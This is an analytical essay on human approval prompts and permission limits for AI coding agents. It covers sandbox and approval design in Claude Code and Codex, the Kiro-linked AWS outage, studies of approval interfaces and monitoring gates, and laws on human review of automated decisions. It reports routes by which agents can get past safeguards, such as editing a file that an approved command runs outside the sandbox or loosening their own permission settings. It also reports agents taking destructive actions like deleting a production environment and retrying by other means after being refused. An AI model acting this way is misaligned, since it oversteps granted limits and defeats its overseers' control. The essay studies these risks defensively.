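*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production agents it examined, configurable boundaries in 16 and user-written policies in 14. It criticises "always allow" options because each click widens the agent's access and no mechanism narrows it again. Claude Code is a partial exception because some of its approvals expire, but the criticism applies to its saved approvals for shell commands. An expiry date would help most for these approvals, since a shell command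 can do almost anything the user can.

A saved rule can allow more than the user intended. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing `devbox run` followed by anything would also allow a recursive deletion, because Devbox, a tool some developers use to start programs, runs whatever command comes next. OpenAI gives similar advice about rules for Python and curl, and warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" that its automated reviewer is supposed to guard.

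If a user has allowed `git add` and the agent submits it joined to a deletion, Codex and Claude Code both check the two commands separately, so the permission does not cover the deletion. Codex applies its rules to more complicated scripts as a whole, so permission for one command in a script does not approve the rest.

An approved command whose effect changes later is harder to protect against. Docker, a program for running software in containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so a user may exempt `docker compose` commands from it. Those commands take their instructions from a file in the project. Anthropic points out that the agent could edit that file and then run it outside the sandbox. The user would see the familiar command, even though its effects had changed.

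When Claude Code tries to edit a file in the folder that holds its settings, the prompt gives the user an option to let it edit its own settings for the rest of the session. That folder can contain permission rules, so a single approval might let the agent loosen the rules that decide which later actions need approval.

### When approval adds to a limit and when it removes one

Claude Code can ask for approval and keep the sandbox in place. In its regular permissions mode, a person approves each shell command as usual, and the command then runs inside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore still protects a developer who approves a harmful command by mistake. The drawback is more prompts, which the sandbox was partly meant to reduce.

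Most sandbox users will probably prefer the other mode, auto-allow, which drops most of those prompts and keeps human review for commands that would go outside the sandbox. This seems sensible if such commands are rare enough to avoid approval fatigue, because each approval removes the sandbox boundary for that command.

When too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI recommends that Codex users allow a specific folder or add a narrow rule instead of teaching the automated reviewer to approve the same requests repeatedly. The same advice makes sense with a human reviewer. A team can decide once, without time pressure, that the agent may write to a particular folder, so nobody has to judge a request to leave the sandbox entirely each time the agent needs that folder.

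The products differ most when nobody is there to answer approval prompts. A Codex user can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, so the agent does what it can within the sandbox's limits. A separate setting, which OpenAI advises against, removes both. Claude Code's bypass mode turns off most prompts and weakens the sandbox. Unless the user or an administrator has locked the settings, the agent can reach any network host that isn't specifically blocked and can retry failed commands outside the sandbox without asking.

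Claude Code has a stricter alternative, *dontAsk* mode, which denies any action that would otherwise need a prompt. Anthropic intends it for automated testing and other restricted environments. Bypass mode is more tempting for someone who is just tired of prompts, because it lets the agent finish work that *dontAsk* would block.

### Limits that survive a yes

Claude Code treats two commands for deleting the user's home folder differently. If the agent tries `rm`, the standard deletion command on Mac and Linux, no saved permission can approve it in advance, but in Manual mode the person at the prompt still can. If the agent tries `Remove-Item`, the PowerShell equivalent, Claude Code refuses in every mode without asking. Only the refusal is a hard limit, and it doesn't depend on whether someone is still reading prompts carefully after answering many of them. People almost never need an agent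 to delete their home folder, so the refusal rarely gets in their way.

Other protections apply only inside the sandbox. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing the files that control its behavior, since a command that could edit them might grant itself more permissions. No permission rule exempts those files, but the protection doesn't cover commands the user approves to run outside the sandbox. Codex makes some of its configuration folders read-only inside the sandbox, and that restriction probably also doesn't apply to commands approved to run outside it.

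Deny rules are more durable, because a person cannot override them at the prompt. In Codex, a rule that forbids a command overrides one that allows it. Users can still edit the deny rules they wrote. In Claude Code, a *mod*, a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code, can also approve an action that a deny rule blocks. By default, mods cannot do this on a computer with administrator settings or in a session using a Team or Enterprise login, so the exception mainly affects individuals.

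Administrators can set the firmest limits. In Codex, they can specify which sandbox modes and approval policies employees may choose, and OpenAI says these requirements override every default. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes newer profiles that bundle an agent's permissions. Once an administrator lists the permitted profiles, Codex denies all others, including any that OpenAI adds later.

An administrator can prevent Claude Code from starting without its sandbox and keep the agent from leaving it. Developers can usually still run commands outside the sandbox by typing them themselves. That exception is reasonable because the limit is meant to restrain the agent, and developers could run the same commands in any other terminal window.

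The strongest protection is to remove what an approval could expose. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, it can use stored secrets while it prepares the environment, but it deletes them before the agent starts work, so even a careless approval cannot give the agent access to them.

### Who is responsible for a misleading dialog

In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported that approval dialogs in several coding assistants misdescribed the action the user was approving. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, Amazon, Google and Cursor treated this as a vulnerability and released fixes. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not released fixes when Wiz published its findings.

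Anthropic disputed that Claude Code had a vulnerability. It argued that a user who trusts a folder and then approves an edit is responsible for that decision, which puts the problem "outside our threat model". A threat model is a description of the attacks a product is supposed to resist. Anthropic had declined Adversa AI's report about the folder-trust dialog for the same reason.

There is a good case for giving the user this authority. The user may know who wrote a project and why it contains something odd, while the coding agent sees only the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* argues that people are the only reliable source of information about what they want, because their written requests leave too much out. It adds that stating a limit directly is more reliable than having a model infer one, and that an attacker who can manipulate the agent might also manipulate a model reviewing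 it. A tool that overruled informed users would also block legitimate work, and some of those users would turn off its protections.

The same analysis cites industry practice as further evidence, since none of the 21 products it examined in April 2026 relied on a model alone to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. This argument is now weaker because Anthropic and Cursor have since made automated reviewers the default for many users. Even in April, the wide use of approval prompts showed only that companies found them practical, not that people answer them well.

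Wiz objected that the dialogs bypassed informed consent. Someone who approves one action has not agreed to a different action that the dialog did not show. Knowing the project doesn't help the user, because the user is judging the wrong description. Wiz recommended that tools work out an action's real effect before asking for approval and flag any write outside the project.

This objection is stronger than Anthropic's defense, partly because Anthropic applies the same principle elsewhere. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the choice would allow. If users have to see what a lasting permission covers, it is hard to explain why a single approval should be valid when they cannot see what it allows.

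Claude Code's bypass mode shows what clearer consent could look like. Before a user first enters it in an interactive session, Claude Code displays a warning and asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Anthropic also warns that this mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions". A user who continues has been told what they are giving up, so their acceptance doesn't mean the same thing as trusting a folder or approving an ordinary-looking edit.

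The dispute is also relevant to whether human approval replaces other safeguards. Anthropic said it did not treat the behavior as a vulnerability because a person had approved the action. Three competitors shipped fixes, so an automated check was at least feasible in similar products, which makes technical difficulty a less convincing explanation for leaving one out. Anthropic has nevertheless made its prompts more accurate. By October 2026, its documentation described prompts that name the actual destination of certain writes, though it is unclear whether Wiz's report led to this change.

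### Letting users write the rules

Even with clearer dialogs, people would still have to answer many of them. A 2026 survey by Michael and Roesner examined permission systems in 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. According to Yan, they found that current systems often make users choose between repeated approvals and automated review that is hard to understand. Rules written in advance could avoid both problems, but Michael and Roesner also found that such rules may not suit later situations.

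Yan's trial compared three groups, with 113 participants in total. One group set such rules in advance, one approved each action, and one relied on an automated reviewer. All participants first judged two example actions in each of the four categories that the rules covered.

The rules made protection worse. People who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer (interval 3.2 to 25.8). They saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time they spent setting the rules.

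Overly generous rules accounted for few of the unrequested actions that went ahead. In the group that wrote rules, "allow" rules let through 15 of the 148 such actions, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

Most bans would have stopped some useful work. A ban on spending, for example, would have blocked payment for the airport ride. Only a ban on reading private information would have stopped no useful work, because both actions in that category were overreach, but participants could not have known this when they wrote their rules. Narrower categories might let people choose "never" more often. Someone who would not ban every deletion might still ban permanent deletion of work records.

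A rule also depends on software recognising which actions it covers. Yan built a system in which a language model labels what a tool can do from its description. On 100 unseen tools, its labels for the type of action matched the human labels exactly for 69 percent, and it identified the main action for 90 percent. Yan chose many of these tools because they were ambiguous or risky, so accuracy on ordinary tools may be higher. The system prompts the user when a label is uncertain, so the main danger is a wrong label given with high confidence. If it wrongly labels a tool as unable to delete anything, the user's ban on deletion will not apply to that tool.

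The user study avoided this problem because the researcher had labelled every action in advance, so the rules people wrote worked perfectly. The people who wrote rules still did worse than the other groups.

### From better prompts to a gate

Hossain and colleagues kept the individual approvals and tried to make them easier to judge. Their interface shows the user's original restriction next to the exact pending action and describes the combined effect of that action and the steps before it. It links this description to a record of what the agent did, so a reviewer can check the description without relying on the agent's account.

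People who used this interface answered 81.7 percent of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57.1 percent for those who saw a conventional prompt. Much of this gain came from the extra information, as did much of the reduction in unsafe approvals. Hossain and colleagues estimated that their interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with a chronological log containing the same facts, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

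The new interface did not help in the hardest cases, where the danger depended on how several earlier steps were connected. People approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the interface and seven of 30 with the log. A single sentence about the combined effect may be too short to explain how the agent's steps produced it.

The researchers also used the record of the agent's actions to enforce the restriction automatically. Their monitor traces where each file's contents came from and compares the pending action with what the user allowed. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When set to block both violations and cases with incomplete evidence, it cut the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3 percent to 5 percent, with a small loss of legitimate work.

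The gate was not tested in the same way as the people who approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests, so the two results are not precisely comparable. Together they suggest that information good enough to improve an approval prompt may be more useful in an automated limit.

With the gate, a system can also respect the user's authority without asking for approval at every step. In the invoice example, the gate would enforce the limit to summary totals even if the user later failed to notice a violation. But someone has to state the restriction first, and Yan's participants seldom chose "never".

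## The AWS outage involving the Kiro agent

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer stopped working in part of mainland China. Customers use it to track their spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. An engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro seems to have had an engineer's permissions from the start, unlike the PocketOS agent, which had come across a powerful token in an unrelated file. A request for authorization may have been the only safeguard that applied specifically to Kiro.

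### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A day after the story, Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error and "misconfigured access controls".

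| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent did | Deleted and recreated an environment | Called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, without describing what Kiro did |
| Permissions | AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators | The engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Second person's approval | Not required, although it normally would be | Made peer review mandatory afterwards |
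| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Effect | Interrupted a system that customers use | Affected one service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries |

The two sides agree on more than Amazon's rebuttal suggests: Cost Explorer went down, an AI tool was involved and the engineer had a great deal of access. An overly broad role could have made the deletion possible, and the agent could still have made a bad decision to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that does not rule out the agent as a contributing cause.

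Amazon gave no duration, so calling the outage "brief" does little to rebut the 13-hour figure. Its extent is also slightly unclear. Amazon said the outage affected one of its 39 regions, which are separate groups of data centers. The cloud-cost consultant Corey Quinn wrote in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Cost Explorer had failed for all of AWS's mainland China division, which has two regions, but he gave no source. Amazon said that storage, computing and databases kept working, and nobody has reported lost customer data.

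The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon, but neither explains what happened.

### Permissions inherited from an operator

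AWS controls access through roles, which are sets of permissions that a person or program can take on. A coding agent on a developer's computer normally uses the AWS credentials the developer has configured. In guidance published in April 2026, AWS warned that developers often give agents their own administrator credentials, or even roles meant for production. If such a role can delete a production database, so can the agent.

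An agent with inherited credentials can therefore do anything those credentials allow, and closer supervision does not narrow its permissions. Kiro's *Privacy and security* describes two modes with the same permissions. In Supervised mode, the user reviews file changes after each of the agent's turns, while in Autopilot the changes take effect without that review.

Amazon said in its defense that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default. That overstates the default safeguards Amazon documented in 2026. According to Kiro's *Autopilot*, the default mode can edit files throughout a project without asking at each step. Shell commands need approval by default, unless the user has added them to a list of trusted commands. An agent could well use a shell command to delete a cloud environment, so Amazon's claim may have been true of the deletion. However, the documentation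 dates from months after the outage and does not show which settings the engineer used.

It is also unclear whether Kiro asked for permission before the deletion. The engineer could have approved a prompt without understanding it or allowed such commands in advance. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests nobody was checking each step. Kiro's option to revert its changes would not have helped much, because it restores files on the user's computer, not a deleted cloud environment.

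### What a narrower role would have changed

Amazon has not published the permissions in the engineer's role. The table assumes that the deletion happened as the Financial Times's sources described it, and that the agent could not get other credentials.

| Agent's role | Could it delete the production environment? | Worst harm still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The engineer's broad role | Yes | Damage to anything else the role covers |
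| Full access to that production environment only | Yes | Loss of that environment |
| Access to that environment without permission to delete | No | A harmful change to its settings or data |
| Full access to a test environment only | No | Loss of the test environment |
| Read-only access to production | No | A leak of data the agent can read |

Restricting the agent to a single environment would have prevented the outage only if it kept the agent out of Cost Explorer's production environment. The reported damage was confined to that one service, so an agent with access only to its production environment might still have caused the same 13-hour outage. Even so, the restriction would have been worthwhile because it would have ruled out a worse mistake elsewhere.

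A read-only role would have stopped the agent from deleting the environment even if no one was paying attention. The agent could still have investigated the problem and proposed a fix, but the engineer would have had to carry it out, which takes longer. An engineer who trusted the agent too much might still have deleted the environment on its advice, but having to run the deletion themselves would have given them more reason to think about it than clicking "approve" does.

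AWS already offers a way to limit an agent's permissions. When a program takes on a broad role, it can attach a *session policy*, which temporarily limits it to the permissions that appear in both the role and the policy. If the role allows reading, changing and deleting, and the session policy allows only reading, the agent can only read. Someone using a ready-made agent such as Kiro cannot add these restrictions while it is running, so AWS recommends creating narrower roles for agents and selecting one beforehand.

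An organization can also attach a *permission boundary*, which caps what a role can do even if someone grants it too many permissions. This would address the fault that Amazon blamed for the outage. A boundary on an engineer's ordinary role would also restrict the engineer, which is another reason to give the agent a separate role.

AWS lets administrators treat an agent and an engineer differently even when they share a role. When an agent uses certain AWS-managed servers that connect agents to cloud services, AWS labels its requests, and an administrator can block deletions that carry the label. The engineer can still delete things directly. But an agent that can run shell commands can send the same deletion without going through those servers, so the request has no label and isn't blocked. Removing the delete permission from the agent's role prevents the deletion in both cases.

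### Was the authorization request a reason for the broad role?

Amazon's explanation is evidence against control substitution. If the role was broader than expected, its breadth was a mistake, and nobody chose it because Kiro would ask before acting. The Financial Times's sources described a more deliberate practice of treating AI tools as extensions of their operators. AWS might have been comfortable with that practice because of the authorization prompt, or it might have reused existing roles because that took less work than designing new ones.

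The evidence for substitution is weak. Amazon mentioned the prompt two months after the outage, in reply to a critical news story, and did not say that it had influenced anyone's decision about permissions. Amazon has also not said when it created the role, so it is unclear whether the prompt came first. The role may predate Kiro, which launched in July 2025. There is also no public comparison with AWS agents that ran without prompts, which might have shown that AWS gave those agents less access.

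The public record does not show whether the prompt was a reason for granting the broad role or only a defense Amazon offered afterwards. It fits the second explanation slightly better, because Amazon described the permissions as an error rather than a considered risk.

AWS's guidance suggests another possibility. It explains that developers often have broad permissions because their judgment serves as a safeguard. For example, an administrator may be allowed to delete any stored file because they can recognize production data and leave it alone. An agent that inherits the administrator's role gets the permission without that judgment. In such cases, a person's judgment did replace a narrower limit, but the decision to rely on it concerned the person's own actions and may have come long before anyone used an agent.

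The role in the outage could plausibly have come about that way, though AWS was writing about its customers and did not mention Cost Explorer. AWS's advice also weakens Amazon's claim that the agent's involvement was a coincidence. It tells customers to assume that an agent might use any permission it has, and to plan for the agent acting faster than a person could and without a person's judgment. Giving an agent a role that would be acceptable for an experienced engineer may therefore be reckless.

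### Peer review as the remedy

Amazon said it had introduced "numerous safeguards" after the outage. Its rebuttal named only one, mandatory peer review for production access. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* also mentions staff training. Amazon presumably corrected the role it had called misconfigured, but it did not say so, and it did not announce narrower roles for agents.

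Peer review, the main remedy Amazon announced, is an odd match for its diagnosis that an automated limit was too loose. Peer review is an extra safeguard if Amazon also tightened the role, but if agents still have their operators' permissions, Amazon is relying on a second reviewer to make up for the missing limit.

How much a reviewer can catch depends on what they review. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered production access for an agent. "Production access" could mean that a colleague approves an engineer's request to enter the production system. The colleague would then decide before the agent had proposed the deletion. They could still ask why the agent needed permission to delete, which might lead to a role with fewer permissions. A colleague who reviewed each change could catch the deletion itself, but would have far more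 to read.

Either version has an advantage over Kiro's own prompt. The engineer who started the task wants it finished and may already have accepted the agent's reasoning, whereas a colleague comes to it fresh. But the colleague has other work to do. Quinn objected that the remedy depends on people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Techzine reports that Amazon also wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Fewer people and more agents would make careful review harder to sustain, though neither figure shows that AWS's reviewers are overloaded.

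Reports of a different set of Amazon outages are not evidence of what AWS changed after the Cost Explorer outage, though they can make the remedy look broader than it was. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, and a senior executive wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in its most critical retail systems. Amazon told Roytburg that AWS was not involved and denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

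### What AWS tells its customers

AWS's published advice is stricter than the remedy it announced. Its *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* lists reusing a person's role for an agent as a practice to avoid. Its *Agent identity and permission management* places roles shared by agents and people at the lowest of five maturity levels. By that standard, the arrangement the Financial Times's sources described would have ranked near the bottom.

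AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* comes close to rejecting outright the use of human review in place of other safeguards. It treats human review as a secondary control that "layers on top of the deterministic gates rather than replacing them". A deterministic gate is a check that gives the same answer every time, such as a scan that stops a release if it finds a password in the code. The paper also recommends giving an agent's connections to outside tools a dedicated, restricted credential instead of the developer's own.

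For the review that remains, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends matching approval to risk:

- An agent can read without asking.
- One person approves low-risk changes.
- Deletions, payments and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may involve several reviewers.

Fixed rules should decide which category an action belongs to, because an attacker's text could cause a model to label a dangerous action as safe. Reviewers should see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, and the possible consequences. If nobody responds in time, the system should normally block the action. A lasting approval should cover only a specific command or resource. AWS advises against approving all future actions of a given type, since that removes human oversight from them.

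Under these rules, a request to delete the Cost Explorer environment would have gone to a reviewer with an explanation of what would stop working. That is much better than a prompt showing only the command. The outcome would still have depended on the reviewer, so AWS also wants restrictions on the agent's permissions.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* also argues for putting automated limits first. It warns that if people must approve everything, approval becomes reflexive and the blame shifts to reviewers "placed in a position to fail". Amazon's public response to its own outage is in tension with that warning, because it blamed a user for an error that a better-designed role could have prevented.

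The same guidance suggests that teams record what the agent recommended, what the reviewer decided and what happened, then relax prior approval for operations with a good record. The outcomes matter most, because a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of safety. Even a long run of good outcomes may reveal little about the risk of rare disasters, so AWS expects some automated limits to remain permanently.

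### Brandwine's criticism of routine approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, criticized routine approval in a June 2026 interview with The Register. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes him as saying that human review "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He expected people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to do well at first but soon do a poor job. He compared them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones.

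Brandwine relied on an analogy and his professional experience, not a measurement, but the decline he described is consistent with Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts. AWS's peer review could still work if engineers seldom need production access, because a colleague may then be able to consider each request properly. If engineers need access many times a day, his criticism is a good reason to expect the review to become a formality.

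His alternative is to hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved each step. He said that every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show that an agent acted on someone's behalf. This helps investigators and may make people deploy agents more carefully, but it cannot stop a deletion. An agent with its own identity can also still hold all of its operator's permissions.

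Amazon therefore combines these identities with automated limits. Brandwine described fixed rules against destructive actions, a cap on each agent's permissions, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Amazon's account of its remedy did not mention limits of this kind. Brandwine did not say when Amazon introduced them or connect them to the Cost Explorer outage, so they may have been a response to it or part of a wider program.

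One of Brandwine's examples closely resembles the outage. An agent asked to upgrade a database can keep trying to delete and recreate it, even without an attacker. Brandwine said that telling the agent it lacks permission does not solve the problem, because it tries another way to do the same thing. Amazon got much better results by explaining to the agent that the deletion would disrupt production and instructing it to avoid that.

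Such an explanation may change what the agent tries, but like any written instruction, it cannot block the action. The agent's persistence also makes narrow permissions harder to set correctly. A read-only role would offer little protection if the engineer's administrator credentials were on the same computer, because an agent looking for a way around the restriction could find them.

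## Laws that relax safeguards when a person decides

Uber and some nuclear plants chose to rely on a person in place of an automatic system. Some laws on automated decisions let every organization they cover make a similar trade. These laws give people extra rights when software alone decides something important about them, such as whether they get a loan. The rights can include getting an explanation of the decision or contesting it. The organization doesn't have to provide these safeguards if a person was sufficiently involved in the decision.

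### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. An organization may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. A law that authorizes automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards. The organization must also tell people about the automated decision and give them meaningful information about its logic.

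Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee genuinely makes the decision, the organization has only its general duties, such as handling data fairly and accurately. The regulation does not define how much human involvement is enough. In its guidance, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, expects the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Board also warns that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement.

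The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a related way of avoiding the rule in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

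If SCHUFA was right, she might never have received a full explanation, because SCHUFA had made no decision to explain and the lender did not know how the score was calculated. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Treating the score as mere preparation would have risked circumventing Article 22.

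The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding another decision-maker at the end of the process. But it concerned the duties of an agency that sells scores, and the court did not say how often a lender's own employees must depart from a score for their review to count.

The EU may also loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission has proposed letting an organization rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative process as of July 1, 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

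### The UK's four safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), an organization can usually make significant decisions automatically if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

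The safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, set out what it expects of a reviewer in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it is still possible to change it
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
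- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

Under the ICO's guidance, a person has to review every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as review either. The ICO also tells organizations to record how the person was involved.

These criteria are demanding but not settled. In a document dated November 13, 2026, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that a particular kind of human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A government could use that power to accept quite superficial review without changing the four safeguards.

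It is also unclear how the criteria will apply to AI agents. In October the ICO asked developers and users of agents for evidence on six themes, including automated decisions. The responses will inform a statutory code, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

The reform changed what an organization gains by adding a reviewer. In the EU, a reviewer can make an otherwise prohibited decision lawful, whereas most automated decisions in the UK are lawful without one, so a reviewer mainly saves the organization from providing the four safeguards. UK organizations therefore probably have less reason to add a token reviewer, but the law also less often requires a person to be involved before the decision takes effect. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* objected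 that, except where sensitive data is used, the change removed an existing right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement.

### California's narrower definition

California's rules apply when a business makes a significant decision using technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. PYMNTS reports that these decisions include granting or denying lending services. The business must notify people beforehand, generally let them opt out, and explain on request how it used the technology. Businesses already using such technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

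Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses the output without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology* quotes the three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three, the business does not have to give notice, allow an opt-out or explain its use of the technology. A business can also refuse an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

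An earlier draft of the rules would have made it much harder to avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. It also covered technology used to "substantially facilitate" a human decision, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, so a lender with a conscientious reviewer could still have owed applicants notice. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the opt-out should cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged caution, and the final definition reflected such concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

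California's privacy agency, the CPPA, rejected a suggestion that businesses could avoid its rules by calling their algorithms AI, because the rules apply whether or not the technology uses AI. Whether the rules apply still depends on what the human reviewer does.

### One loan refusal under three laws

Suppose a self-employed courier applies for a loan to buy a van. The lender's own software scores the application and recommends refusal, partly because it imported the courier's sales figures incorrectly. The table compares a refusal by the software alone with a refusal by an employee whose involvement meets the local legal test.

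| | The software refuses the loan | The employee refuses the loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | The lender needs one of the three exceptions. If it relies on a contract or consent, the courier can obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the refusal. The courier can also learn about the logic. | Article 22 and the duties attached to it do not apply. |
| UK | The refusal is generally lawful, but the lender must provide all four safeguards. | The four safeguards lapse. |
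| California | The lender must give notice beforehand, offer an opt-out or a human appeal, and explain how it used the software. | These duties lapse. |

In all three places, the courier can still ask to see their personal data and have mistakes corrected. But after the employee's refusal, these particular rules no longer require the lender to explain what counted against the application. Without that explanation, the courier might have no reason to request the data and find the wrong sales figures.

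The employee sees the same figures as the software, so they are likely to miss the same error. The courier knows the real sales figures, so telling them why they were refused and letting them object could catch a mistake that a diligent employee would miss. Even careful review by the employee is therefore not an adequate replacement for this safeguard.

If the employee merely confirms the recommendation, all three laws should treat the refusal as automated. But the lender is the first to judge whether its employee's involvement was meaningful. If the lender wrongly decides that it was, it will not offer the extra rights, and the courier may never learn that there was anything to challenge.

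The result could also differ if an outside agency calculated the score. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling would require the agency to comply with Article 22 if the lender drew strongly on its score, whatever title the lender gave its employee. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal law already covers, including most data about personal loans and many uses of credit reports. To avoid those exemptions, the courier in this example wants a business loan and the lender calculates its own score.

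Other laws can still protect people when a human makes the decision. US federal law generally requires a lender to give its reasons for refusing credit, or at least tell the applicant how to obtain them, whether software or a person decided. In the UK, LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, points out that decisions outside Article 22 may still be subject to requirements for human review and transparency. A public body therefore cannot assume that adding a reviewer removes all of its duties.

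### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mostly treats a reviewer as an additional safeguard. It classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

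A company that meets Article 14 still has to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and make the system accurate and secure. Article 14 directs human oversight in particular at risks that remain after the company has met these other requirements, as a layered defense would. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on the output of many high-risk systems, even when a person made the final decision. Once that right applies to credit scoring, it would help the courier where Article 22 does not.

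Article 6(3) comes closer to letting human review replace other safeguards. It exempts systems in the listed high-risk fields if they pose no significant risk of harm and meet one of four conditions, two of which depend on people making or checking the assessment. One covers a system that looks for patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, provided it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". For example, software might flag a teacher whose grades have suddenly become harsher, for someone to check. The other covers a system that only prepares material for an assessment.

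If the exemption applies, the company avoids the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, though it must document why it thinks the system qualifies. The Act does not define "proper human review", so the exemption could invite the same superficial checking as Article 22. But a system that profiles people can never qualify. Scoring a loan applicant is profiling, so a lender could not avoid the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer.

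These rules do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for essential services such as credit, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Until the credit requirements apply, EU loan applicants depend mainly on Article 22, under which a reviewer can remove protections.

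### Green's case against oversight requirements

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Of the 41 policies Green examined, some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasized that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required meaningful human input.

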